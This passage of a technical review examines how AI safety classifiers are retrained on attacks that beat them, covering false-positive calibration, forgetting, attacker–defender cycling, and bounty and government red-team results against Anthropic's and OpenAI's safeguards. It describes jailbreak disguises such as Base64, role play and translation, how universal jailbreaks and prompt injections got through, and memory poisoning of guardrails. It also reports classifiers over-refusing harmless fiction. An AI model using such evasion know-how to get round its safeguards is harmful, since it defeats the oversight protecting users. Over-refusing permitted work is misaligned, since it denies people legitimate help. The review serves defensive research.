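Without harmless look-alikes in the training set, hard and random attacks had nearly the same effect, because both made the model refuse most prompts that resembled an attack. When look-alikes were included, training on the hardest attacks instead of random ones lowered the attack success rate by 3 points but raised refusals of look-alikes by 19. A smaller model showed the same trade-off. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare the models at equal refusal rates, so the hardest attacks may simply have made the model more cautious.

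Matched examples can also remove a shortcut without teaching anything better. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads a user's request together with the output of a tool, such as an email search. It flagged 80% of harmless outputs when the request came from the attack data. After training on mixed-up pairs of requests and outputs, it no longer made this error, but it ignored the request. The classifier was apparently too small to learn how the request and output relate.

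### Holding the false positive rate fixed

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and choose a new threshold after each retraining. To allow a false positive rate of 1%, the developer scores a large sample of harmless prompts and sets τ so that 1% of them score at or above it. In tests at Cisco, Berlin (2026), *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, used a version of this that covers every threshold at once. The actual rate was off by at most 2.3% of the target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and by 7.2% at a target of 0.01%. These results show that developers can keep the overall rate stable from one version to the next, but not how many attacks a classifier trained on failures still catches at that rate.

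The sample has to resemble real traffic, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that collections of harmless instructions can differ a lot from what users type. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a guardrail compares an AI agent's replies with known text. The chosen threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies, but on new harmless tasks it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. Recall on the first model also fell from 11 of 19 cases to 1.

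An overall false positive rate can also hide the role-play problem. If a service receives a million harmless prompts and 9,900 of them are role play, a classifier that blocks all of those and nothing else has a false positive rate of 0.99%. It meets a 1% limit but is useless to anyone who writes fiction. Training can produce this kind of concentrated error, as it did in *CHASE*, where the defender refused most harmless requests involving fiction. Developers therefore need to measure the rate separately for each disguise that appears in their attack data.

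### Limiting the share of failures

Capping the share of failures keeps ordinary examples in the training set, which protects performance on ordinary traffic. The classifier in *WildGuard* (2024) needed both real users' prompts and adversarial prompts in its training data. Removing the real users' prompts lowered F1 by 10.3 points on a test of real chats, and removing the adversarial prompts lowered it by 8.4 points on adversarial prompts.

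A cap helps much less with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Xue and colleagues tested something close to a cap by varying the weight on harmful examples, with general instructions making up the rest. The chat model refused all the harmless rewrites of harmful requests when harmful examples had all the weight, and it still refused 71% when that weight was cut to 20%. For rewrites that shared less wording with the harmful requests, refusals fell from 96% to 45%.

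The share of failures in the training data varies widely between systems. The loop supplied less than 2% of the training data in Sharma and colleagues' system, while attacks made up about 11% of the injury classifier's. Hard examples make up about three quarters of what SESG keeps from a new batch, but perhaps 1% of all the classifier's training data. None of these studies varied the share of failures in a safety classifier while holding the total amount of data and the false positive rate fixed, so there is no tested figure to recommend.

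A cap on the share of failures in the whole training set probably controls the wrong quantity. In a set of 200,000 examples, 1,000 harmful role-play prompts are only 0.5%, but if the set contains no other role play, the classifier can learn to block all role play. A limit on the harmful share within each attack family would address this, and the developer could meet it without removing any attacks by adding harmless prompts that use the same disguise.

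## Forgetting earlier attacks and going in circles

The fourth premise in the case for failure curricula is that earlier fixes last. Retraining can undo an earlier fix in two ways.

A classifier can become vulnerable to earlier attacks again through overwriting or circling. Overwriting can happen because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training it on a new attack can change the parameters that helped it recognize an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even when nobody is attacking the classifier. A developer who trains only on the latest successful attack can also cause circling, by giving attackers a reason to return to an older one. Circling can happen even if the developer trains every version from scratch, when there is nothing to overwrite.

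Protecting the old parameters helps only against overwriting. Training on old and new attacks together helps against both problems, as long as one model can learn both sets.

### A game with two attack families

Suppose a developer has a fixed false positive budget and can choose between two versions of a classifier. The table shows how often each attack family gets past each version.

| | Family A | Family B |
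|---|---|---|
| Version tuned to A | 5% | 50% |
| Version tuned to B | 50% | 5% |

Attackers switch to family B after the developer deploys the version tuned to A, then return to A after the developer retrains on B. Each retraining cuts the success rate of the attacks that prompted it from 50% to 5%, so every progress report shows a large improvement. But attackers who choose the more effective family still succeed half the time in every round.

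If the developer instead picks a version at random for each prompt, attacks from each family succeed 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5% of the time. No other split has a better worst case, because using one version more often raises the success rate of the family it handles badly. This protection only works if attackers get one try. If they can resend a prompt until both versions have judged it, the prompt gets through whenever either version passes it, which happens for at least 50% of the prompts in each family.

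The developer could run both versions on every prompt and block whatever either one flags, which would let through at most 5% of each family. But the false positive rate could double, so the developer would have to raise the thresholds and lose some recall.

A single classifier trained on both families might let through 10% of each within the same budget, which would beat random choice even against attackers who get only one try. If the model is too small to learn both families, it might let through 30% of each, which is worse than random choice.

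### Why answering the latest attack may never settle

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between attack and retraining can go on forever, even with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. In their model, the attacker can shift each feature by up to ε.

Suppose a feature averages +0.2 for harmful inputs and −0.2 for harmless ones, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.5. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, so the attacker shifts the averages to −0.3 for harmful inputs and +0.3 for harmless ones. Retraining on these inputs makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the original feature the other way, to +0.7 for harmful inputs, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues show that the classifier never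 converges if it has enough weak features like this one and a strong enough penalty on large weights.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. At this equilibrium, the classifier gives weak features no weight. Training also reaches a robust solution if it accounts for how the best attack changes as the weights change, instead of fitting one fixed batch of attacks at a time.

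Training on every attack so far would also stop the cycling in this example. While the weight is positive, each new attack adds harmful inputs that average −0.3, and while it is negative, each adds inputs that average +0.7. The overall average therefore moves toward zero, and so does the weight. This requires the two attacks to accumulate in roughly a 70:30 ratio, which happens automatically if the developer keeps attacking the current version and storing the results. An equal mixture wouldn't work, because its average is +0.2.

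This resembles fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each side responds to the average of the other's past moves. In zero-sum games with finitely many moves, these averages approach an equilibrium. But if the developer has only the two versions in the table, whichever one it deploys lets through half the attacks in one family. To get the 27.5%, the developer has to keep the old version and choose between the two at random.

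Multiplicative weights is a rule for adjusting those probabilities. After each round, the developer multiplies the probability of using version i by exp(−η · ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the success rate of that round's attack against version i, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Group DRO uses the same kind of update to give more weight to badly handled families. With a suitable η, the standard bound on the average success rate over T rounds is

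27.5% + 45% · √( ln 2 / (2T) )

where 45% is the difference between the best and worst rates in the table. The bound is 33.4% after 20 rounds and 30.1% after 100. It applies to the average only. Balcan and colleagues point to earlier work in which both sides used rules of this type and their moves kept cycling.

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the idea to games with too many strategies to list. The developer keeps a collection of classifiers and a collection of attackers, tests every classifier against every attacker, and uses the results to calculate the best mixture for each side. The developer then trains a new classifier against the mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of classifiers, and adds both to the collections. In the two-family game, the next classifier would train on equal amounts of A and B.

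The guarantees behind these methods depend on assumptions that don't hold for language attacks. Attackers can invent a family that isn't in the table, and developers can't predict from the old results how well it will work. Neither an automated attacker nor a training run reliably finds the best response. Judge errors distort the success rates. The game isn't exactly zero-sum, since developers also care about harmless users and attackers care about effort. The theory still gives developers a good reason to keep old attacks in the training data, but they can't rely on its numerical bounds.

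### A grid for measuring forgetting

To see what a classifier has forgotten, a developer can test every version against the attacks from every round. Let R(t,k) be the share of attacks from round k that version t stops. After T rounds, the average drop from each earlier attack's best score is

F = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σₖ [ maxₜ R(t,k) − R(T,k) ]

where k runs from 1 to T − 1 and t runs from k to T. All versions should have the same false positive rate, or one that flags more of everything will appear to have forgotten nothing.

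Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, report a complete grid of results for image classifiers. They trained a classifier on one attack and then introduced three others. The ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks change pixel values within different kinds of limit, StAdv slightly warps the image, and ReColor shifts its colors. The table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images when each update used only the newest attack.

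| Latest training attack | ℓ₂ | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

By the end, accuracy had fallen by 4.1 points on ℓ₂, 50.6 on StAdv and 12.0 on ℓ∞, an average drop of 22.2 points. The average is misleading because the classifier had lost nearly all its protection against StAdv. Accuracy was 2.5% when an attacker could use whichever of the four attacks worked on each image.

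Accuracy on the ℓ₂ attack fell by 24 points after the second round. Training on the related ℓ∞ attack restored it fully in the third round, without any further training on ℓ₂. A developer who tested only the first and last versions would have missed this serious drop.

The grid doesn't show why protection was lost, but training a fresh model on all the attacks together can help explain it. When Dai and colleagues did this, their best model was 37.4% accurate against the worst of the four attacks. A single model can therefore do much better than 2.5%, so the loss came mainly from training on one attack at a time.

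### Old prompts and fresh attacks

A grid of stored prompts can also make a classifier look safer than it is, because each prompt was written to beat an earlier version. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, measured this effect on four generations of Google's Gemma chat models. For each model, Mitra used an evolutionary search to look for the best prompt in each of 288 combinations of attack strategy, encoding and harm category, then replayed each model's prompts on the other three.

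Replayed prompts produced a harmful answer 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% for prompts from a fresh search. Fresh attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2 in every run (33.7% versus 19.0% on average). But replayed prompts from the other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time, so a developer who tested it only with replayed prompts would have missed most of its weaknesses.

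The low replay rates don't show that Google fixed the old weaknesses either. Prompts found on newer models succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time against Gemma 1, which had no training against them. More likely, the search fits its prompts closely to one model. The collections also include many prompts that failed on their original target, which lowers the replay rates further.

These were separate chat models of different sizes, tested with three searches each, so the results are weak evidence about overwriting in a classifier that receives updates. The replay figures may also understate how often replayed prompts would get past a classifier. On Gemma 3, 44% to 46% of replayed prompts avoided a refusal, though most of the answers were harmless. An input classifier decides only whether to let a prompt through, so this non-refusal rate may be closer to what its developer would see.

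A developer should therefore test each old attack family with both the stored prompts and new ones that the current attacker writes using the same technique. Qi and colleagues' test of DARWIN at seven stages is better in this respect, because they saved the attackers themselves and let them adapt to each classifier.

### Retraining from the base on everything

The most direct remedy is to return to the original model and train it on all the data collected so far. The classifier then learns old and new attacks together, instead of learning the newest ones last and forgetting the others. However, training takes longer with each round.

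The best evidence for this in a safety classifier comes from Ming and colleagues' SESG, whose scores on earlier threats barely fell over six rounds. Small losses still occurred within rounds. In the role-play round, the score on classical Chinese was 93.8 after the first stage of training, down from 95.2 in the previous version. The reinforcement learning stage, which draws on all the accumulated data, raised it to 96.4. Ming and colleagues don't compare starting fresh with updating the previous version on the same data, so the stored data may explain most of the retention. Starting fresh also lets the developer discard a bad version without carrying its errors forward.

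Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, use the same remedy to harden a chat model. An attacking model analyzes its failed prompts, proposes new strategies and stores the prompts that succeed. The chat model then trains on the stored attacks, paired with refusals, and on ordinary instructions. Each round starts again from the original chat model to limit forgetting.

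With eight tries per request, the attacker raised its success rate against the original defender from 55% to 73% as it learned. Retraining the defender cut the rate to 4%. The attacker then improved to 9%, and a second retraining lowered this to 7%. Stories and role play made up about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions became more common. An attacker going in circles would also start by changing strategies, but this defender still had the earlier attacks in its training data.

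The defender seems to have kept its earlier protection. One published attack, which hides requests in code, succeeded 68.5% of the time against the original defender and never against either retrained version. After the second round, none of the six published attacks tested succeeded. But Wang, Qin and colleagues ran only two rounds, and they don't report how the first round's attacker did against the final defender. They also don't compare restarting with continuing from the previous version, so the benefit of restarting is unclear.

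### Replaying a sample

Replay saves computing time by updating the current classifier on new attacks mixed with some old ones. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to train a classifier that checks an AI agent's actions against an operator's rules, such as a limit on bank transfers. Each of its ten training rounds updates the previous version on new and saved examples, half violations and half permitted actions.

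On test scenarios kept out of training, the share of cases in which a violation got through fell from 19.6% to 8.2%. The share of permitted cases blocked rose from 3.6% to 7.5%, so some of the improvement may come from stricter blocking. The results show that replay can work over ten rounds in a classifier, but these overall rates don't show how much forgetting it prevented or whether protection against any one kind of violation got worse along the way.

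Dai and colleagues give a more direct comparison, though for images. They apply prioritized replay with α = 1 to whole attack families, so each known attack's share of the training equals its share of the current total error. When the classifier starts to forget an attack, its error on that attack rises and training draws the attack more often. Training keeps drawing every attack and updating its error, so the shares can adjust in time.

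They also tested a penalty on how far an attack moves the classifier's raw outputs. If h(x) is the output for an ordinary image and h(x′) the output for an altered one, the penalty is the average of

max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

The difference in a classifier's loss between two attacks is provably limited by how far each attack can move its outputs, plus a sampling error. So a classifier whose outputs barely move under either attack can't do much worse on one than on the other.

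The table shows results after all four attacks. "Worst-case accuracy" means that the attacker uses the most successful attack on each image.

| Update method | Ordinary accuracy | Average drop | Worst-case accuracy | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 22.2 points | 2.5% | 3.11 |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 90.5% | 19.5 points | 19.2% | 4.24 |
| Error-weighted replay | 86.6% | 3.5 points | 29.4% | 2.34 |
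| Error-weighted replay, with penalty | 87.6% | 2.8 points | 34.9% | 3.35 |
| Hardest known attack for each image | 83.6% | 1.5 points | 36.0% | 8.45 |

Replay made the largest difference. This is good evidence that a failure curriculum can preserve protection against old attacks if it keeps them in the pool. None of these updates drew old attacks evenly, so they don't show whether weighting by error works better.

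The penalty helped mostly at the start. After initial training on ℓ₂ attacks alone, the classifier's worst-case accuracy across all four attacks was 31.3% with the penalty and 1.2% without it. The three updates then added less than 4 points to the 31.3%. On two other image datasets, retraining from scratch did better than updating. For text, a similar penalty could discourage the classifier from scoring a plain prompt and its disguised version differently. DARWIN also encourages similar scores by training on both versions with the same label.

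Replay protects earlier fixes only while the old attacks stay in the pool. The self-play system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* removes an attack from the pool once the chat model resists it. This concentrates training on current failures, but the attack is no longer in the pool for retraining if the model later forgets how to resist it. A developer can avoid this by giving solved attacks less weight instead of deleting them.

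### Penalizing changes to important weights

A developer who can't keep old attacks, perhaps for privacy reasons, can try to protect the parameters that handled them. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method, minimizes

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σⱼ Fⱼ · (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new attacks, θⱼ* is the old value of parameter j, and Fⱼ estimates how much the old predictions depend on that parameter. Training can freely change parameters that matter little but keeps the important ones near their old values.

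The strength λ is hard to set. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, describes the general trade-off between preserving so much that the model can't learn new attacks and so little that it forgets the old ones. The penalty also doesn't improve on how the old version handled an earlier attack family, so a weakness that attackers had already found there can survive. None of SESG, DARWIN, AgentPolicyForge and AdaptiveGuard uses this penalty, so they offer no evidence on how well it would protect a safety classifier.

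### Small adapters and AdaptiveGuard

An adapter leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small number of trainable ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer uses W + BA in place of its weight matrix W, where A and B are much smaller matrices. With an adapter of rank 32, a 768 × 768 layer has 49,152 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. Removing the adapter restores the original classifier exactly. But if every update changes the same adapter, training on a later attack can still overwrite what it learned from an earlier one.

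AdaptiveGuard is the best-known test of adapters in a safety classifier. It is meant to detect unfamiliar attacks and learn them automatically. Yang and colleagues built it on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, and first trained it on about 19,000 short prompts, 64% of them harmful.

To decide whether a prompt is unfamiliar, the system takes its internal representation f(x) and measures the distance to the average harmless and the average harmful training prompt:

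d_c(x) = √( (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) )

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, so a difference counts for more along a direction in which ordinary prompts vary little. If the smaller distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and starts an update.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the classifier could flag unfamiliar prompts, using 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, with a precision of 96.8%. Some of the ten types may not have been entirely new to it, because it had been trained on about 17,000 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts. These results imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would trigger about 35,000 unnecessary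 updates daily, and the system as described has no separate step for checking the labels used in those updates.

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues had the classifier make a prediction on one jailbreak prompt at a time and then train on it. They held out half the prompts of each attack type for testing. The classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, compared with four for Llama Guard with the same kind of adapter. But they reset the classifier before each new attack type, so this experiment can't show whether learning one attack made it forget another.

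They also trained the classifier on all ten attack types in sequence without resetting it. When it trained on all the available examples, it detected 100% of the test prompts of every type. When training on each type was supposed to stop at 95% detection, average detection was 98%, with 86% for Base64 and 92% for translation into Zulu.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifier remembers earlier attacks, but their procedure tests each type after its own update. In the terms of the grid, they report only the diagonal. They describe no final test of all ten types on the last version, which is the test that would reveal forgetting. (The 86% and 92% are puzzling, since training was supposed to continue until 95%. The stopping rule may have used different prompts from the final score.)

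A bigger problem is that every update used a harmful prompt. A classifier that learned to block everything would also detect 100% of all ten attack types and show no forgetting. The only check against this is the F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts, which comes from the runs with resets. Its median was 85% with adapters and 80% when Yang and colleagues updated all the parameters.

Of those 954 prompts, 640 are harmful. If the score is F1 for the harmful class, a classifier that flags every prompt gets 80.3%. Full fine-tuning scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after every attack type, so it may have produced a classifier that flagged nearly everything. Beating full fine-tuning by 5 points would then be weak evidence of good retention. An F1 of 85% is also compatible with very different false positive rates. The classifier would wrongly flag about 17% of harmless prompts if its recall were 80%,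 and about 58% if its recall were 95%.

More encouragingly, the adapter version's F1 changed by at most 0.4 points during the updates, so the adapter apparently did little damage to the classifier's earlier abilities. But the ordinary prompts used for this score contain no disguises, so the classifier could have learned to block all Base64 or all role play without affecting it. A fair test would include harmless prompts in all ten disguises and rerun every attack type on the final version.

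Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their own six threats and found detection much less reliable. The detector never flagged false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice, because those prompts look ordinary, so the system never learned protection against them that an adapter could preserve. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the training batch. They still gave AdaptiveGuard the whole batch for those four, and it reached F1 scores of 86 to 94 on them, compared with 19 and 70 on the two it had missed.

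### Storing attacks in a memory

A system can also leave all its parameters unchanged and look up past attacks when a new prompt arrives. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a detector that stores internal representations of attacks and harmless prompts and uses them to judge similar prompts later. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) turns past attempts into written safety rules that guide a chat model. Neither method can overwrite old knowledge through training. But Ming and colleagues point out that memory-based systems can only store an attack after encountering it, and that they generalize weakly to variants.

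*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested each version of a rule-based guardrail against the attacks from each round. In each of four rounds, an attacker revised its prompts to get past the guardrail. A second program analyzed the successful attacks, wrote new rules and checked them against harmless prompts. The guardrail's success rate against the newest attacks rose from 0% to 45%, and the attacker needed an average of 11.1 turns to breach it, up from 1.5. Later versions also stopped more of the attacks from every earlier round, with few false alarms.

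This is evidence that a guardrail can improve without forgetting, but the method itself makes forgetting unlikely. If a system only adds blocking rules, every prompt that an old version blocked stays blocked. False alarms, however, can only accumulate. If each rule wrongly blocks 0.02% of harmless prompts and the errors don't overlap, 100 rules wrongly block 2% of them. Removing or narrowing a rule fixes this, but may let an old attack through again.

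Attackers can also poison a memory that updates itself. If the system misclassifies an attack as harmless and stores it with that label, it may let similar attacks through later. Ming and colleagues keep SESG's human confirmation step partly to make such poisoning harder, although the step slows the response.

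## Testing a retrained classifier against attackers who adapt

Developers can use stored attacks to check that earlier fixes have lasted, but not to predict how a classifier will do against the next attacker. Attacks are stored because an older version of the classifier missed them, and that alone makes the newer version look better. Suppose a developer trains two versions on the same data with different random seeds. Each misses 10% of attacks, and their errors are unrelated. On the attacks the first version missed, it scores 0% and the second scores 90%, although neither is better overall. Real versions share many errors, so the false improvement is usually smaller.

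OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chat models in this way, without their classifiers. The test prompts came from attacker models instructed to beat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59.0% of them, depending on the category, while the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3%. OpenAI notes that the older models' low scores are expected because the attackers targeted those models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so Astra's own scores are more informative than the gap between the models.

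The loop's own attacker is also a poor choice for testing the classifier, because any technique it never uses will be missing from both the training data and the test. In *CHASE*, for example, the weakness against translated prompts showed up only in a separate test.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that training the chat model Gemini to resist prompt injection helped less against adaptive attacks than against stored ones. The training cut the success rate of stored attacks from 92% to 18%, a reduction of about 80%. Adaptive attacks on the hardened model showed a reduction of only about 47% on average, and one still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

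Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than static ones. Static attacks did better in eight of 24 comparisons. An adaptive search can use up its budget on a poor line of attack, so a tester should run both kinds. The researchers acknowledge that they used the same attack algorithms in training and testing, so even the 47% may be too optimistic if an attacker uses a different method.

Researchers who re-attack published defenses with methods adapted to them have generally found those defenses much weaker than first reported.

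### How to run a fair comparison

To find out whether a failure curriculum produces a better classifier than simpler retraining, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a scheme of attack families and set whole families aside before anyone generates an attack. A family held out later may already have influenced the attacker's strategies. These families must also stay out of the validation data, as they did in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, or the developer may tune the training to suit them.
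2. Train three versions from the same starting classifier. One uses the failure curriculum, one draws evenly from the same pool of attacks, and one uses a static dataset collected before the loop began. All three get the same number of training examples and the same budget for finding attacks. A fourth version, trained only on plain harmful requests, would show how much of the gain depends on attack data at all.
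3. Set each version's threshold on harmless prompts that no version trained on, so that all have the same false positive rate. Include harmless prompts in every disguise and check the rate for each disguise separately.
4. Freeze the parameters, thresholds and filters. Then measure recall on the held-out families and on stored attacks from every earlier round.
5. Attack each frozen version separately, using attackers that had no part in its training. State in advance how many attempts they get per request, how much computing time they can use, and what they can see of the defense.
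6. Repeat the whole procedure with other random seeds and other held-out families.

Matching two classifiers' false positive rates takes a large set of harmless prompts. If a classifier flags 10 of 10,000 harmless prompts, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Two classifiers with the same measured rate could therefore have true rates that differ by a factor of three. With 100 flags in 100,000 prompts, the interval narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%. The choice of rate also matters, because classifiers can rank differently at 5% than at 1%. *Beyond AUROC* uses both limits, 5% for comparison with earlier detectors and 1% because it is closer to what a real service needs.

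Prompts from the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so adding more prompts doesn't make up for having few families. If the curriculum beats even sampling on four of five held-out families, the evidence is still weak, because if the two methods were equally good, the curriculum would win on at least four families 19% of the time. With five families, three seeds and three training methods, the developer has to run 45 loops. The number of loops is probably one reason published comparisons are less complete. For instance, Qi and colleagues matched the training budgets in their DARWIN comparison but reported no false positive rates for the alternatives.

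### A win that disappears at matched thresholds

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a classifier on 10,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks from held-out families. Both versions start with a threshold of 0.5.

| Training | Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampling | 0.5 | 800 | 50 |
| Failure curriculum | 0.5 | 860 | 200 |
| Failure curriculum | Raised to match even sampling | 712 | 50 |
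| Even sampling | Lowered to match the curriculum | 914 | 200 |

At the shared threshold, the curriculum seems to cut missed attacks by 30%, from 200 to 140. But it also flags four times as many harmless prompts. When both versions flag 50 harmless prompts, the curriculum catches 88 fewer attacks than even sampling. When both flag 200, it catches 54 fewer. The curriculum has made the classifier give higher scores to everything, while making it worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts. (The last two rows assume that each version's raw scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for attacks and one for harmless prompts. A developer with real scores would simply count.)

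This problem can affect published results. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested two chat models together with their safeguards. Astra's system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a stricter version of GPT-5.6 Sol's system that refused 4.7% of harmless requests would refuse about 86% of the harmful ones, slightly more than Astra's did. This estimate is rough because neither system has a single threshold. Astra's safeguards may well be better, but the refusal rates alone don't establish that.

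### The human tests of Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested four successive classifier systems with people who were paid to break them. In the last system, which they call production-grade, a probe scores every exchange while the chat model writes. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and adds almost no computation. If its score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also evaluates the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

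The probe can tolerate many false alarms because it passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier instead of blocking them. Its scores also agree less with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agree with each other, so it should be harder to fool the probe and the classifier at once. The whole system adds about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that evaluated every exchange.

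The tests largely followed the bounty program for the first Constitutional Classifiers and used the same standard for a harmful answer. Participants could earn up to $35,000 for finding a universal jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production queries refused |
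|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade (probe, then both) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of all queries, a figure that includes any genuine attacks. The false positive rate wasn't measured, but it can't be much higher than this, since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless.

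This is strong evidence that the production-grade system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the system before it. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would produce one vulnerability or none 48% of the time. The production-grade system also refused somewhat more traffic, so a stricter threshold could explain part of any improvement. There is stronger evidence that evaluating the prompt and response together helps. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the system with separate classifiers.

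The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading checklists, and reduced the rewards for methods that worked on fewer questions. The practice material probably helped attackers, while the lower rewards may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes. The systems didn't all guard the same chat model either.

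A bounty program can also miss attacks that better-equipped attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers run in sequence, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK and US government testers also found universal jailbreaks in earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which led to changes in the system's architecture.

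For quicker comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 stored exchanges from people whose attacks had never entered the classifiers' training data. Holding out the attackers as well as their prompts prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognizing a particular person's style. But they chose the weights for combining classifiers on the same exchanges they used to report the results. This probably did little harm, since equal weights worked nearly as well for the main combination. Although all the classifiers had the same refusal rate on ordinary chats, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did. Equal refusal rates on ordinary chats therefore don't guarantee equal rates on the topics where harmless users are most likely to be blocked.

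Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks "can lead to overfitting on limited test cases" and recommend regular attacks by people. Software faults can also let attacks through, as in the first bounty program, so testers need to attack the whole deployed system as well as the classifier.

### Retests of OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards together against both old and new attacks. It found no material regressions on known jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. But new automated searches found jailbreaks that these tests had missed and that got the system to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations, which it continues to test against new and adapted attacks.

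The attackers in these searches could often read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so the test was stricter than an ordinary outside attack. Four private red-teaming firms, which saw less of the system, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A clean result from one group of attackers is therefore weak evidence about what another group would find. OpenAI's results cover the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of retraining the classifier on its failures.

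The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar results with earlier models. It developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The security vendor Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, though it had extensive inside information about the system. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours for its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6* system card. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so developers can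 no longer assume that only skilled people will find them.

### What each measure misses

Attack success under a fixed budget is the most practical measure for comparing training methods, because a developer can allow the same number of attempts against every version. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts in 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. But these figures don't show how quickly the rate would rise with more attempts, or whether one successful prompt would work in many scenarios. The attacks also came from competitions held before Astra's release, so the result has the usual weakness of stored attacks.

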